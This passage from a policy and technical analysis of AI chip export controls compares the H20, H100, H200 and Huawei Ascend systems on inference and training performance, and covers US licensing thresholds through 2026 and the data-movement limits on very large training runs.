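The comparison is quite different for inference, which means running a trained model. A model can process all the words of a question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, so the H20 is slow at this step. But the model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chips must read the model's parameters and a cache of intermediate results for the text so far from memory. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, puts utilisation at about 10 percent when chips generate text, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training, because they spend much of their time fetching data.

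Chips can share the cost of reading the parameters by working on several texts at once. Suppose a model has *P* parameters of two bytes each and generates *b* texts together. Each new token takes two operations per parameter, so one step for all the texts takes

reading time = 2*P* ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2*Pb* ÷ computing performance

Reading from memory takes longer than arithmetic when *b*, the number of texts processed at once, is smaller than the chip's computing performance divided by its memory bandwidth. This ratio is about 290 for the H100 and 37 for the H20. With up to 37 texts, the H20 is 18 percent faster than the H100 because its memory is 18 percent faster. The two chips are equally fast at about 43 texts, and with 290 or more, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast.

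This calculation leaves out the cache, and each text needs its own. For Llama 3 70B in 16-bit numbers, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 10.5 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens, so memory limits how many texts a server can work on at once. The next table assumes that eight chips hold one copy of the model, fill the remaining memory with caches for texts of that length, and don't overlap communication with other work.

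| Eight chips | Texts that fit | Time for one step | Of which communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 47 | 23.7 ms | 0.5 ms | 1,980 |
| H800 | 47 | 24.3 ms | 1.1 ms | 1,930 |
| H20 | 59 | 24.3 ms | 0.6 ms | 2,430 |
| H200 | 94 | 30.3 ms | 1.0 ms | 3,110 |

The H20 produces 23 percent more tokens than the H100, despite having a seventh of its computing performance. This agrees with published estimates. Patel and colleagues estimate that the H20 is more than 20 percent ahead of the H100 in inference. Somala estimates that the H20 produces 20 percent more tokens per second at peak, and takes 25 percent less time between tokens when it works on few texts at once.

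In this example, the H800's slower links make it only about 2 percent slower than the H100. The example ignores the short fixed delay before each message, which matters more in inference than in training because inference messages are smaller. But Nvidia's cut to the H800's bandwidth didn't affect that delay much, so the conclusion holds for a model that fits into one server. A large mixture-of-experts model spread over many servers depends far more on links, as DeepSeek's limit of 67 tokens per second over InfiniBand shows.

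Better algorithms can remove the H20's advantage. Somala reports that DeepSeek's attention method shrinks the cache by more than 90 percent. If the cache in the example were a tenth of its size, about ten times as many texts would fit, and arithmetic would become the H20's bottleneck. Eight H100s would then produce more than twice as many tokens as eight H20s. Fast memory would still be an advantage for very long texts. Software that makes a chip faster can therefore also make a limit on computing performance more effective, because a competitor with more computing performance gains more from it.

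### Why reinforcement learning made the H20 more useful

In the original kind of pretraining, developers could treat training and inference as separate. Reinforcement learning relies on inference, because most of its work is generating the text the model trains on. With Beam, for example, generating text took four to five times as many chips as training. IFP points out that developers also use inference to produce synthetic data for other kinds of training, and that the US controls date from when inference played little part in developing a leading model.

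Suppose a run on H100s spends 80 percent of its chip-hours generating text and 20 percent training on it. If an H20 generates 20 percent faster but trains 6.7 times more slowly, the same run on H20s takes

0.8 ÷ 1.2 + 0.2 × 6.7 = 2.0

times as many chip-hours. In pretraining the factor would be up to 6.7. A developer who owns both kinds of chip can do better still by generating on H20s and training on H800s. The H20s then need to send only finished texts, and receive updated parameters from time to time.

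The figure of two is favourable to the H20. Developers who generate training data don't have a customer waiting for each answer, so they can process many more texts at once, and large groups of short texts give an advantage to chips with more computing performance. The long chains of reasoning in current models reduce that advantage, because their caches fill the memory before the group gets large.

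### Bandwidth limits return in April 2025

IFP reports that by spring 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips. Those orders equalled about 200,000 H100s in TPP and almost 1.6 million in memory bandwidth.

The US restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but the restriction didn't affect the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the threshold as 2 GB/s per square millimetre and note that the rule doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor. IFP proposed two ways to close this gap: controlling any data-centre chip packaged with memory that needs a licence when sold alone, or making memory bandwidth a third measure alongside TPP and performance density.

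IFP also argued that the order probably broke the ban on supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers, which covered even AI chips that were otherwise uncontrolled. A system could count as a supercomputer on its 32-bit speed, whatever its 64-bit speed, if it reached 200 petaflops within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). About 2,700 H20s reach that speed, and IFP estimated they would fit in little more than a third of that space. To stay below the limit, the three buyers would have had to split their chips among almost 500 separate clusters.

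The definition of a supercomputer does not include link speed, although chips that are close together are easier to connect. A link test remained in the list of chips covered by the supercomputer rule, which included any chip that could exchange at least 150 GB/s with others or do at least 8 trillion operations per second. Every data-centre AI chip meets the second threshold, so the first makes little difference.

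Shortly after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. IFP took this to confirm that the exports violated the supercomputer rule. Nvidia said only that the government had told it that it wanted to address the risk of the chips being used in supercomputers.

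The government informed companies individually instead of publishing thresholds. The Financial Times reported that Intel had told its Chinese customers that a chip needed a licence if it had at least 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, at least 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, or at least 1,700 GB/s of the two combined. The H20's memory bandwidth is almost three times the first figure, while its NVLink bandwidth alone is below the second. The H20 therefore needed a licence because of its memory bandwidth, and would still have needed one with slower links.

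The requirement did not stop sales for long. The government began granting licences for the H20 in August 2025, and in December it agreed to let approved customers buy the much faster H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The rule that followed in January 2026 contains none of the three figures.

Somala warned in March 2025 that delaying restrictions is especially harmful with inference chips. Older chips soon become uncompetitive for training, but a chip one generation old may still run inference at 60 to 70 percent of the current generation's speed. Chips that China bought before a restriction therefore remain useful for longer if they are used for inference.

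### The January 2026 rule

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which the Bureau published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, changed how officials review licence applications for certain chips. They had normally refused a licence for any chip above the 2023 thresholds. They now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and the exporter meets a list of conditions. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

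The rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, but exporters must report it in their application, along with TPP, memory bandwidth, memory size and peak power consumption. The Bureau defined interconnect bandwidth as the total transfer rate in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, excluding connections to other chips in the same package. An independent American laboratory must then test samples from every shipment and confirm that the chips don't exceed the reported figures. The government could later add a limit on interconnect bandwidth using the same definition and tests.

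The definitions also count any connection to memory as memory bandwidth unless it already counts as interconnect bandwidth. A maker could in theory use this exception to give a chip access to more memory through its links, whose bandwidth the rules don't limit. Current links are too slow to make that attractive. The H200's NVLink carries less than a tenth as much data per second in one direction as the chip's own memory does.

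The rule made the H200 available, although the chip would have failed both parts of the 2022 test. The H200 has better links and memory than the H800 and the same arithmetic performance.

The conditions restrict quantities instead. The total TPP of a product that an exporter sends to China may not exceed half the total that American customers have received of the same product. Since both totals count the same chip, at most one chip can go to China for every two that go to American customers. This also prevents Nvidia from selling a chip designed only for China, as it did with the H800 and H20, because such a chip would have no American sales to count against. According to the Federal Register, the chips must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Exporters must show that the sales won't delay American orders and describe how the buyer will keep military and other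 forbidden users from accessing the chips remotely.

### How large the gap is

To estimate how far each set of rules holds China back, Del Sozzo and colleagues divide the TPP of the B300 by that of the best Nvidia chip the rules allow. The gap is 3.54-fold under the 2022 rule, 23.6-fold under the 2025 rules and 3.54-fold again with the H200. The 2025 figure is based on the same TPP and density thresholds that had applied since October 2023, so it doesn't reflect a further tightening.

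These figures imply a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300. Its TPP in 16-bit arithmetic is only 36,000, and the higher figure comes from its extra speed with 4-bit numbers. The next table adds the other gaps, using the B300 speeds given earlier.

| Best Nvidia chip allowed | Gap in TPP | In 16-bit arithmetic | In memory bandwidth | In NVLink bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800, under the 2022 rule | 3.54× | 2.3× | 2.4× | 4.5× |
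| H20, under the 2023 to 2025 thresholds | 23.6× | 15× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| H200, since the policy change | 3.54× | 2.3× | 1.7× | 2.0× |

The H800 and H200 have the same TPP, although the H200 has more than twice the link speed and would generate about 60 percent more text in the example above. The H20's TPP is far lower than either's, which accurately reflects how it compares in pretraining but not in much of inference.

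The 3.54-fold gap under the 2022 rule is also partly hypothetical. While that rule was in force, the best chip Nvidia could sell in China, the H800, had the same TPP as the best American chip, the H100. If the rule had stayed in force, Nvidia could have sold China a B300 with slower links and kept the gap at zero. The estimate compares an old chip made for China with a new American one because the government changed the rule before Nvidia could make a newer version for China.

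The January limit allows a slightly higher TPP than the H200's. A chip with a TPP just under 21,000 would reduce the gap to 2.7. But fixed thresholds fall behind as American chips improve. Rubin's 8-bit speed gives it a TPP of 140,000, almost nine times the H200's, though it is only about four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic.

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that a dollar bought 5.16 times as much TPP in a B300 as in an H20, but only 2.57 times as much as in an H200. This gap in performance per dollar is more relevant for a buyer who can get as many chips as it can pay for. All these estimates assume that the controls work and that nobody outside them sells comparable chips. They also leave out Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries, which the government addressed in November 2026.

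### The measures in use in December 2026

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that export rules don't cover providing computing power over a network. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to avoid the limits.

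Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for controlled chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s or 214 B300s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 had about 32 million TPP. At the speed DeepSeek achieved per chip, a customer just below the threshold could repeat V3's pretraining on H200s in about five months.

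The total covers "linked data centers", which are facilities that share resources and balance their workloads over a network as a unified whole. Chips at two sites therefore count together if the operator runs the sites as one system, regardless of the speed of the connection between them. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

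Neither law firm lists a change to the limits for individual chips among the rule's main provisions. The chip measures in use are therefore these:

| Measure | What it decides | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| TPP and performance density | whether a data-centre chip needs a licence | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 |
| TPP and memory bandwidth | whether officials consider an application for China case by case | below 21,000 and below 6,500 GB/s |
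| Combined TPP | whether exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that serves Chinese companies | above 12 million |
| Interconnect bandwidth | nothing by itself, but exporters must report it | none |

TPP has considerable advantages as the main measure. A limit on it is harder to get around than a limit on link speed. Developers found ways around the H800's slow links without buying more hardware, but the only general remedy for an H20's slow arithmetic in pretraining is to buy several times as many chips. That remedy fails if supply is short, and IFP argues that Nvidia's production, not demand, limits its sales. TPP can also be added up over a whole data centre, whereas the combined link speed of thousands of chips would be a poor measure of how well they work together.

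The case against relying on TPP starts with how chips perform at inference. The H20 order shows how far TPP can undervalue a chip. The government has since added a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s, but this doesn't correct the problem, because the H20 and even the H200 are well below it. IFP wanted a memory limit to block the H20, whereas the January rule uses memory bandwidth to set which faster chips may be sold.

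Leaving links unlimited also makes it easier to compensate for weak chips by using many of them, as the H20's low requirement of 3,000 tokens per step showed. The objection is stronger when the weaker chips are cheaper and more plentiful. When supply is short, as it was for most buyers of Nvidia's chips, fast links can't make up for having too few chips.

Adding a link limit to the January thresholds would have slowed training modestly. If the government had allowed the H200 only with links limited to the H800's 400 GB/s, a step in the eight-chip example would take at most 27 percent longer. On the H20, the best chip available under the earlier thresholds, the same step takes more than five times as long as on an H200.

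## Huawei's systems: weaker chips with more links

The Chinese company Huawei makes AI chips that are much slower than Nvidia's, but it connects far more of them with fast links. Although US export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking equipment from its suppliers, Huawei can build its own networks. Its systems test whether better links can make up for weaker chips. Nvidia's H20 also combined slow arithmetic with fast links, but usually in servers of eight chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384.

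### How the CloudMatrix 384 connects its chips

The chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the network, which Huawei calls the Unified Bus. Twelve racks hold a total of 48 servers with eight chips each, and four more racks hold only switches.

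Each server contains seven switch chips, each with 16 links to 16 different switch chips in the switch racks. Each switch chip in the racks has 48 ports, one for every server. Data sent to another server passes through a switch in the sending server, one in the switch racks and one in the receiving server. The links leaving a server can carry as much data as its AI chips can send, so all 384 AI chips can send at full speed at once. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth is less than 3 percent lower between servers than within one, and that communicating between servers adds less than a microsecond of delay.

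Nvidia connects the 72 chips in its racks with copper cables. Fast signals fade within a few metres in copper, so Huawei's network, which spans 16 racks, needs optical fibre, with transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) counts 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip, most of them in the scale-up network. Nvidia announced a 256-chip optical system in 2022 but never produced it, because the transceivers and a second tier of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

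### Per chip, per system and per watt

The table compares the CloudMatrix 384 with the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the same period. It combines totals and ratios from Patel and colleagues with Epoch AI's figures for single chips. Link speeds are for one direction only.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 rack | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit performance per chip, TFLOP/s | 780 | 2,500 | 0.31 |
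| Memory per chip, GB | 128 | 190 | 0.67 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip, TB/s | 3.2 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Scale-up link per chip, TB/s | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 16-bit performance of the system, TFLOP/s | 300,000 | 180,000 | 1.7 |
| Memory of the system, TB | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth of the system, TB/s | 1,230 | 580 | 2.1 |
| Scale-up links of the system, TB/s | 154 | 65 | 2.4 |
| Power | | | 4.1 |
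| 16-bit performance per watt | | | 0.40 |
| Memory bandwidth per watt | | | 0.53 |
| Link bandwidth per watt | | | 0.58 |

Nvidia outperforms Huawei in every per-chip comparison, including link bandwidth. Huawei's chip has more link bandwidth only relative to its computing speed. A 910C can do about 1,950 operations in the time it takes to send one byte, compared with about 2,800 for a GB200 chip. The main advantage of Huawei's network is that it connects more chips.

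Huawei's whole system outperforms Nvidia's because it has five times as many chips. Matching its computing performance takes 120 Nvidia chips, or fewer than two racks. Huawei's system performs worse per watt, but Patel and colleagues consider this a minor drawback in China, which they describe as short of silicon but not of electricity.

### What the larger network adds

Faster links can't raise a chip's peak speed. A GB200 chip at 40 percent utilisation does 1,000 trillion useful operations per second. Nvidia's chips reach at most about 85 percent of their peak in plain matrix multiplication. A 910C that never waited for data and reached the same percentage would do 660 trillion, so even with perfect links it would be a third slower than the GB200. Faster links could be enough for the 910C to match a poorly used Nvidia system, since it would need only 52 percent utilisation to match the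 chips that trained Reflection's Beam.

Joining 384 chips instead of 72 doesn't help tensor parallelism much. The formula used earlier for Llama 3 70B shows that about 15 Ascend 910C chips or 11 GB200 chips can share a layer before communication takes longer than arithmetic. Either group would fit in a 72-chip rack.

Expert parallelism can benefit more, because Huawei's chips keep their 0.4 TB/s in groups of up to 384. A group of more than 72 Nvidia chips has to send some of its traffic over the scale-out network, which carries only 0.1 TB/s per chip even on the newer GB300 racks.

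Huawei's own measurements of this advantage come from inference. Zuo and colleagues spread DeepSeek-R1 over 320 dies, with one expert on each, and generated 1,943 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 on H800s. The test conditions differed, and the 910C's memory is almost as fast as the H800's, so the links don't account for all of Huawei's result.

### Models trained on Ascend chips

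Huawei had trained a large model before it could rely on the new network. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30.0 percent utilisation, up from 18.9 percent in an earlier set-up with 4,000 chips. It planned the run for the 910B, the 910C's predecessor, in servers joined by a network much slower than the links inside each server.

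Huawei's engineers simulated about 10,000 model designs and chose one with wide layers, which do more arithmetic per byte sent. Sending a token separately to each of its eight experts can take eight transfers between servers. Huawei's method sends three copies between servers, then distributes them over the faster links inside each server. A better pipeline schedule cut idle time from 19.0 to 10.5 percent.

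Despite good utilisation, the run was slower than DeepSeek's training of V3, a model of similar size. The 6,000 Ascend chips processed 1.46 million tokens per second, while DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s processed about 3.2 million. Each H800 therefore processed more than six times as many tokens per second as each Ascend chip. DeepSeek's higher utilisation, 39 to 44 percent, explains a factor of 1.5 at most. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the Ascend chips' lower peak speed.

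The training of a newer model shows how the larger network helps. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from the Xingchen AGI Lab of the state-owned operator China Telecom, describes a model pretrained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. It has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The lab divided the parameters among the chips within each SuperPoD, Huawei's name for a system like the CloudMatrix. The chips fetch parameters over the fast network, and only gradient sums cross the slower links between SuperPoDs.

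This arrangement saves enough memory to train without pipeline stages, which leave chips idle. In a test on 1,024 chips, it shortened a training step by 13 percent, from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. An improved pipeline schedule alone had reached 34.2 seconds. The gain isn't due only to the links, because the lab also changed the size of the small batches and how communication overlapped with arithmetic. Removing duplicated work from the optimiser then saved another 9 percent with no hardware changes.

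Using many chips also causes delays that come from neither the links nor the arithmetic. Ordinary processors in each server prepare data and assign tasks to the AI chips, and one late server can hold up the rest. China Telecom reserved processor cores for training and moved background tasks elsewhere, which raised throughput by 1 to 2 percent on 512 chips and by 5 to 10 percent on 8,192.

Chip counts from different teams may not be comparable, because some may count each Ascend 910C package as one chip while others count its two dies separately. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports fine-tuning the smaller DeepSeek-V4 on 128 910Cs in eight servers, or 16 per server. A CloudMatrix server holds eight packages, so the team probably counted dies. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) calculates utilisation from a peak of 353 TFLOP/s per chip, which also fits a single die. If China Telecom counted the same way, its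 model was trained on 4,096 packages.

Other companies have also moved training to Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan built LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, using Huawei's chips and no Nvidia hardware, according to *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The team that refined a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips used about 1,000 910Cs, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026).

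Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a full training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI gives this as an example of how immature Huawei's software is. Later successes by Meituan and China Telecom suggest that the software has improved, although they trained different models.

### The Ascend 950 and its larger systems

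Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, relies even more on links. Epoch AI puts its 8-bit performance at 1,000 TFLOP/s, about half that of the H100 from 2022. The 950's link carries 1.0 TB/s in one direction, 2.5 times as much as the 910C's and slightly more than the B300's, Nvidia's chip. To avoid waiting on its link, the 950 needs to do only 1,000 8-bit operations per byte sent, compared with about 5,000 for the B300.

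Huawei also reduced the silicon in each chip, from two dies of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400. Epoch AI suggests this is probably because the 950 depends more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose process produces more defective chips when the dies are large. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan.

The largest system planned for the 950 joins 8,192 chips. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a 1,024-chip version and credits Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, with the idea of a "group army" of chips. Huawei has cut the delay at each switch from 2 microseconds to 200 nanoseconds. Customers outside China have been able to rent clusters of 950s since 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

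At 8,192 chips, Huawei can no longer let every chip send to every other at full speed. The network joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the whole system. Each chip can send 1.0 TB/s into this network, but traffic to distant chips may have to share narrower links. Epoch AI notes that Huawei doesn't publish the figures needed to judge how much bandwidth remains between distant chips.

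Training might tolerate a large loss of bandwidth. By DeepSeek's rule for the larger V4, each gigabyte per second is enough for 6.1 TFLOP/s of expert arithmetic, so a 950 at full 8-bit speed needs about 160 GB/s. Its links would still be fast enough if they lost five sixths of their bandwidth to congestion. By the same calculation, faster links would add little because the chip's arithmetic would already be the bottleneck.

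Huawei's next generation can reach the same total with half as many chips. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) describes 4,096 chips with a combined 8 million TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, about as much as 8,192 Ascend 950s. Huawei replaces 40,000 plug-in optical modules with 5,500 units placed close to the chips, which saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. Huawei can therefore reduce some of the power that a large optical network uses through better engineering.

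### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. To compare their total computing performance, it converts the chips into H100 equivalents, based mostly on 8-bit speed. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges that most favor Huawei, it is 6 percent.

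High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's bottleneck. The next table shows how Epoch AI expects Huawei to get around it. Each chip's contribution is calculated from its speed.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower Chinese memory of another type | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign stockpile and smuggling | 340,000 |
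| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | three quarters Chinese, one quarter smuggled | 160,000 |

Half of the chips have no high-bandwidth memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, and it reads 1.6 TB/s from its memory, half as much as the 910C. The 950DT has the same processor but reads 4 TB/s from memory.

Epoch AI's figures for smuggling are speculative, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

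### One training run or a whole industry

Patel and colleagues conclude that having five times as many chips more than makes up for each being a third as fast. The evidence mostly supports this for a single training run. A system of 8,192 Ascend 950s has twice the 8-bit performance of DeepSeek's H800 cluster, so at the same utilisation it could repeat V3's pretraining in about 27 days. The 950DTs expected in 2026 would fill 39 such systems. Huawei's chip shortage therefore doesn't prevent runs of that size, provided the software works and the owner can keep thousands of chips and optical links running.

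The argument fails for China's total supply, because the CloudMatrix uses more high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of. Its 384 chips contain 3,072 stacks of this memory, while the 120 Nvidia chips that match its computing performance contain 960. Nvidia's stacks are larger, but the CloudMatrix still uses more than twice as many gigabytes.

In April 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could draw on 13 million stockpiled memory stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Huawei could use a design that needed so much memory partly because it had bought the memory before the United States restricted it.

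By September 2026 Huawei had installed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C, according to TechNode. If each has 384 chips, 1,000 systems have about as much computing power as 300,000 H100s. Nvidia produces that much in roughly five days at Epoch AI's 2026 rate. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that the founder of the AI company MiniMax gave its new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power was the biggest constraint in building it.

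More memory alone would not close the gap. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's usable Chinese supply in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's computing performance per gigabyte will grow from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's. Huawei plans to respond by stacking layers of processor circuits, but the first Ascend chip built that way is not due until 2030.

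## The largest training runs: when moving data becomes the limit

In the eight-chip example, the H800's slower links made a training step at most 27 percent longer. The case for limiting link speed is stronger if that penalty grows with the size of the run, as Nvidia's Bill Dally predicted in 2023. Epoch AI's model of very large runs supports that prediction in principle. In the model, H100s start to lose much of their efficiency when a three-month run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. The largest known run of 2026 used about a twentieth as many operations.

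### Why a larger run leaves each chip less to do

Training runs rarely last longer than six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, because developers don't want to release an outdated model. A larger run therefore needs more chips. The chips all share one batch of tokens per step, and the batch can't grow as fast as the number of chips without wasting data.

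The next table shows the effect for H100s running for three months at 40 percent utilisation. It assumes 20 training tokens per parameter and a batch size that grows with the sixth root of training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that this ratio of tokens to parameters makes the best use of a given amount of compute.

| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | H100s | Tokens per batch | Tokens per chip | Time per step |
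|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 320 | 5 million | 16,000 | 22 s |
| 10²⁶ | 910 billion | 32,000 | 11 million | 350 | 4.8 s |
| 10²⁸ | 9.1 trillion | 3.2 million | 24 million | 7.5 | 1.0 s |
| 10³⁰ | 91 trillion | 320 million | 51 million | 0.16 | 0.2 s |

With 100 times the compute, the model and the training data each grow tenfold, but the batch only doubles. The run therefore has to fit almost five times as many steps into the same three months, and 100 times as many chips have to exchange results within each shorter step.

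An H100 must process about 2,500 tokens per step to keep computing while gradients are averaged, even if the eight chips in a server add up their gradients first. In a training run of 10²⁶ operations, each chip has only 350 tokens per step, so developers must also split the model, which adds traffic. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), the paper behind Epoch AI's model, shows that traffic grows most slowly if developers increase all forms of parallelism together. But the data each chip sends still grows relative to the arithmetic it does.

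When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation is expected to fall in inverse proportion to roughly the third or fourth root of the number of chips. With the fourth root, 16 times as many chips run at half the utilisation, so the cluster does eight times as much work. When delay is the bottleneck, adding chips doesn't speed up training at all.

### The critical batch size

Each training step estimates the gradient from a sample of text. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate, which lets the optimiser make a larger change to the parameters. Up to a point, doubling the batch therefore halves the number of steps. The critical batch size is the size beyond which this benefit quickly shrinks. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation from McCandlish and colleagues (2018):

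progress per step = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

Suppose the critical batch size is 4 million tokens and a model would need a million steps with an unlimited batch.

| Batch, tokens | Progress per step, share of the maximum | Steps | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 5 million | 5 trillion |
| 4 million | 50% | 2 million | 8 trillion |
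| 16 million | 80% | 1.25 million | 20 trillion |
| 64 million | 94% | 1.06 million | 68 trillion |

Increasing the batch size from 1 to 4 million tokens saves 60 percent of the steps but uses 60 percent more data. Going from 16 to 64 million saves only 15 percent of the steps and more than triples the data. The limit on batch size is soft, since a developer in a hurry can accept processing some extra data to finish sooner.

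The critical batch size rises as a model improves. A good model's remaining errors are small and hard to tell from chance, so it takes more text to find out which way to adjust the parameters. Researchers disagree about how fast the critical batch size rises. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that it grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. Their formula multiplies this by a constant, which Epoch AI gives as 17.75 and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives as 22.91. For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of 27 or 35 million tokens, depending on the constant, while DeepSeek used batches of 63 million.

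A small experiment also suggests that the formula is cautious. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on 10.4 billion tokens, with batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The final loss, a measure of prediction error, varied by no more than 0.004, although the formula puts the critical batch size at about a million tokens. Tests at the scale of the largest runs would be more useful, but they are expensive. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) says the cost of experiments has limited research on which batch size gives the best final model.

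### Epoch AI's model

A direct test would take millions of chips, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulation. For a given amount of training compute, it sets the model's dimensions and batch size, tries every way of dividing the work, and looks for the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. The simulated model contains only the large matrix multiplications, which account for most of the arithmetic in a real one. The simulation also assumes that most communication overlaps with arithmetic, that chips never fail, and that experts get equal shares of the tokens.

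Training counts as efficient in this analysis until utilisation falls below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain. The clusters consist of eight-chip servers joined by InfiniBand.

| Chip | Limit for ordinary models (operations) | Limit for mixture-of-experts models (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 (2020) | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 (2022) | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |

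The H100 has a lower limit than the older A100. An H100 server does about three times as much arithmetic as an A100 server but has only twice the network bandwidth, so its chips run short of data sooner. Any given run still takes fewer H100s than A100s.

A developer can go beyond the efficient limit by paying for chips that are partly idle. The absolute limit comes from delay. In each step, data must pass through every layer forwards and backwards, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way, and each multiplication and the exchange that follows take a minimum time however many chips share the work. A run can finish on time only if

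4 × layers × delay ≤ training time × batch size ÷ (20 × parameters)

The right-hand side is the time available for one step. Epoch AI assumes a delay of 9 microseconds. Half of that is the shortest time an A100 took to complete any matrix multiplication in tests, and the other half allows for the network. With 120 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and three months of training, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10³¹ operations to train. Each step then lasts about 4 milliseconds, in which light travels less than 900 kilometres through optical fibre.

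### What would move the limits

Most of the figures below come from the simulation. The figure for a longer run comes from a simpler formula in the same paper, in which the limit grows with the square of the training time.

| Change to the H100 cluster or the training run | Limit of efficient training (operations) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Nine months instead of three | 2 × 10²⁹ |
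| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all chips and a tenth of the delay | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch grows as Zhang and colleagues found | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Batch grows as DeepSeek reported in 2024 | 3 × 10³³ |

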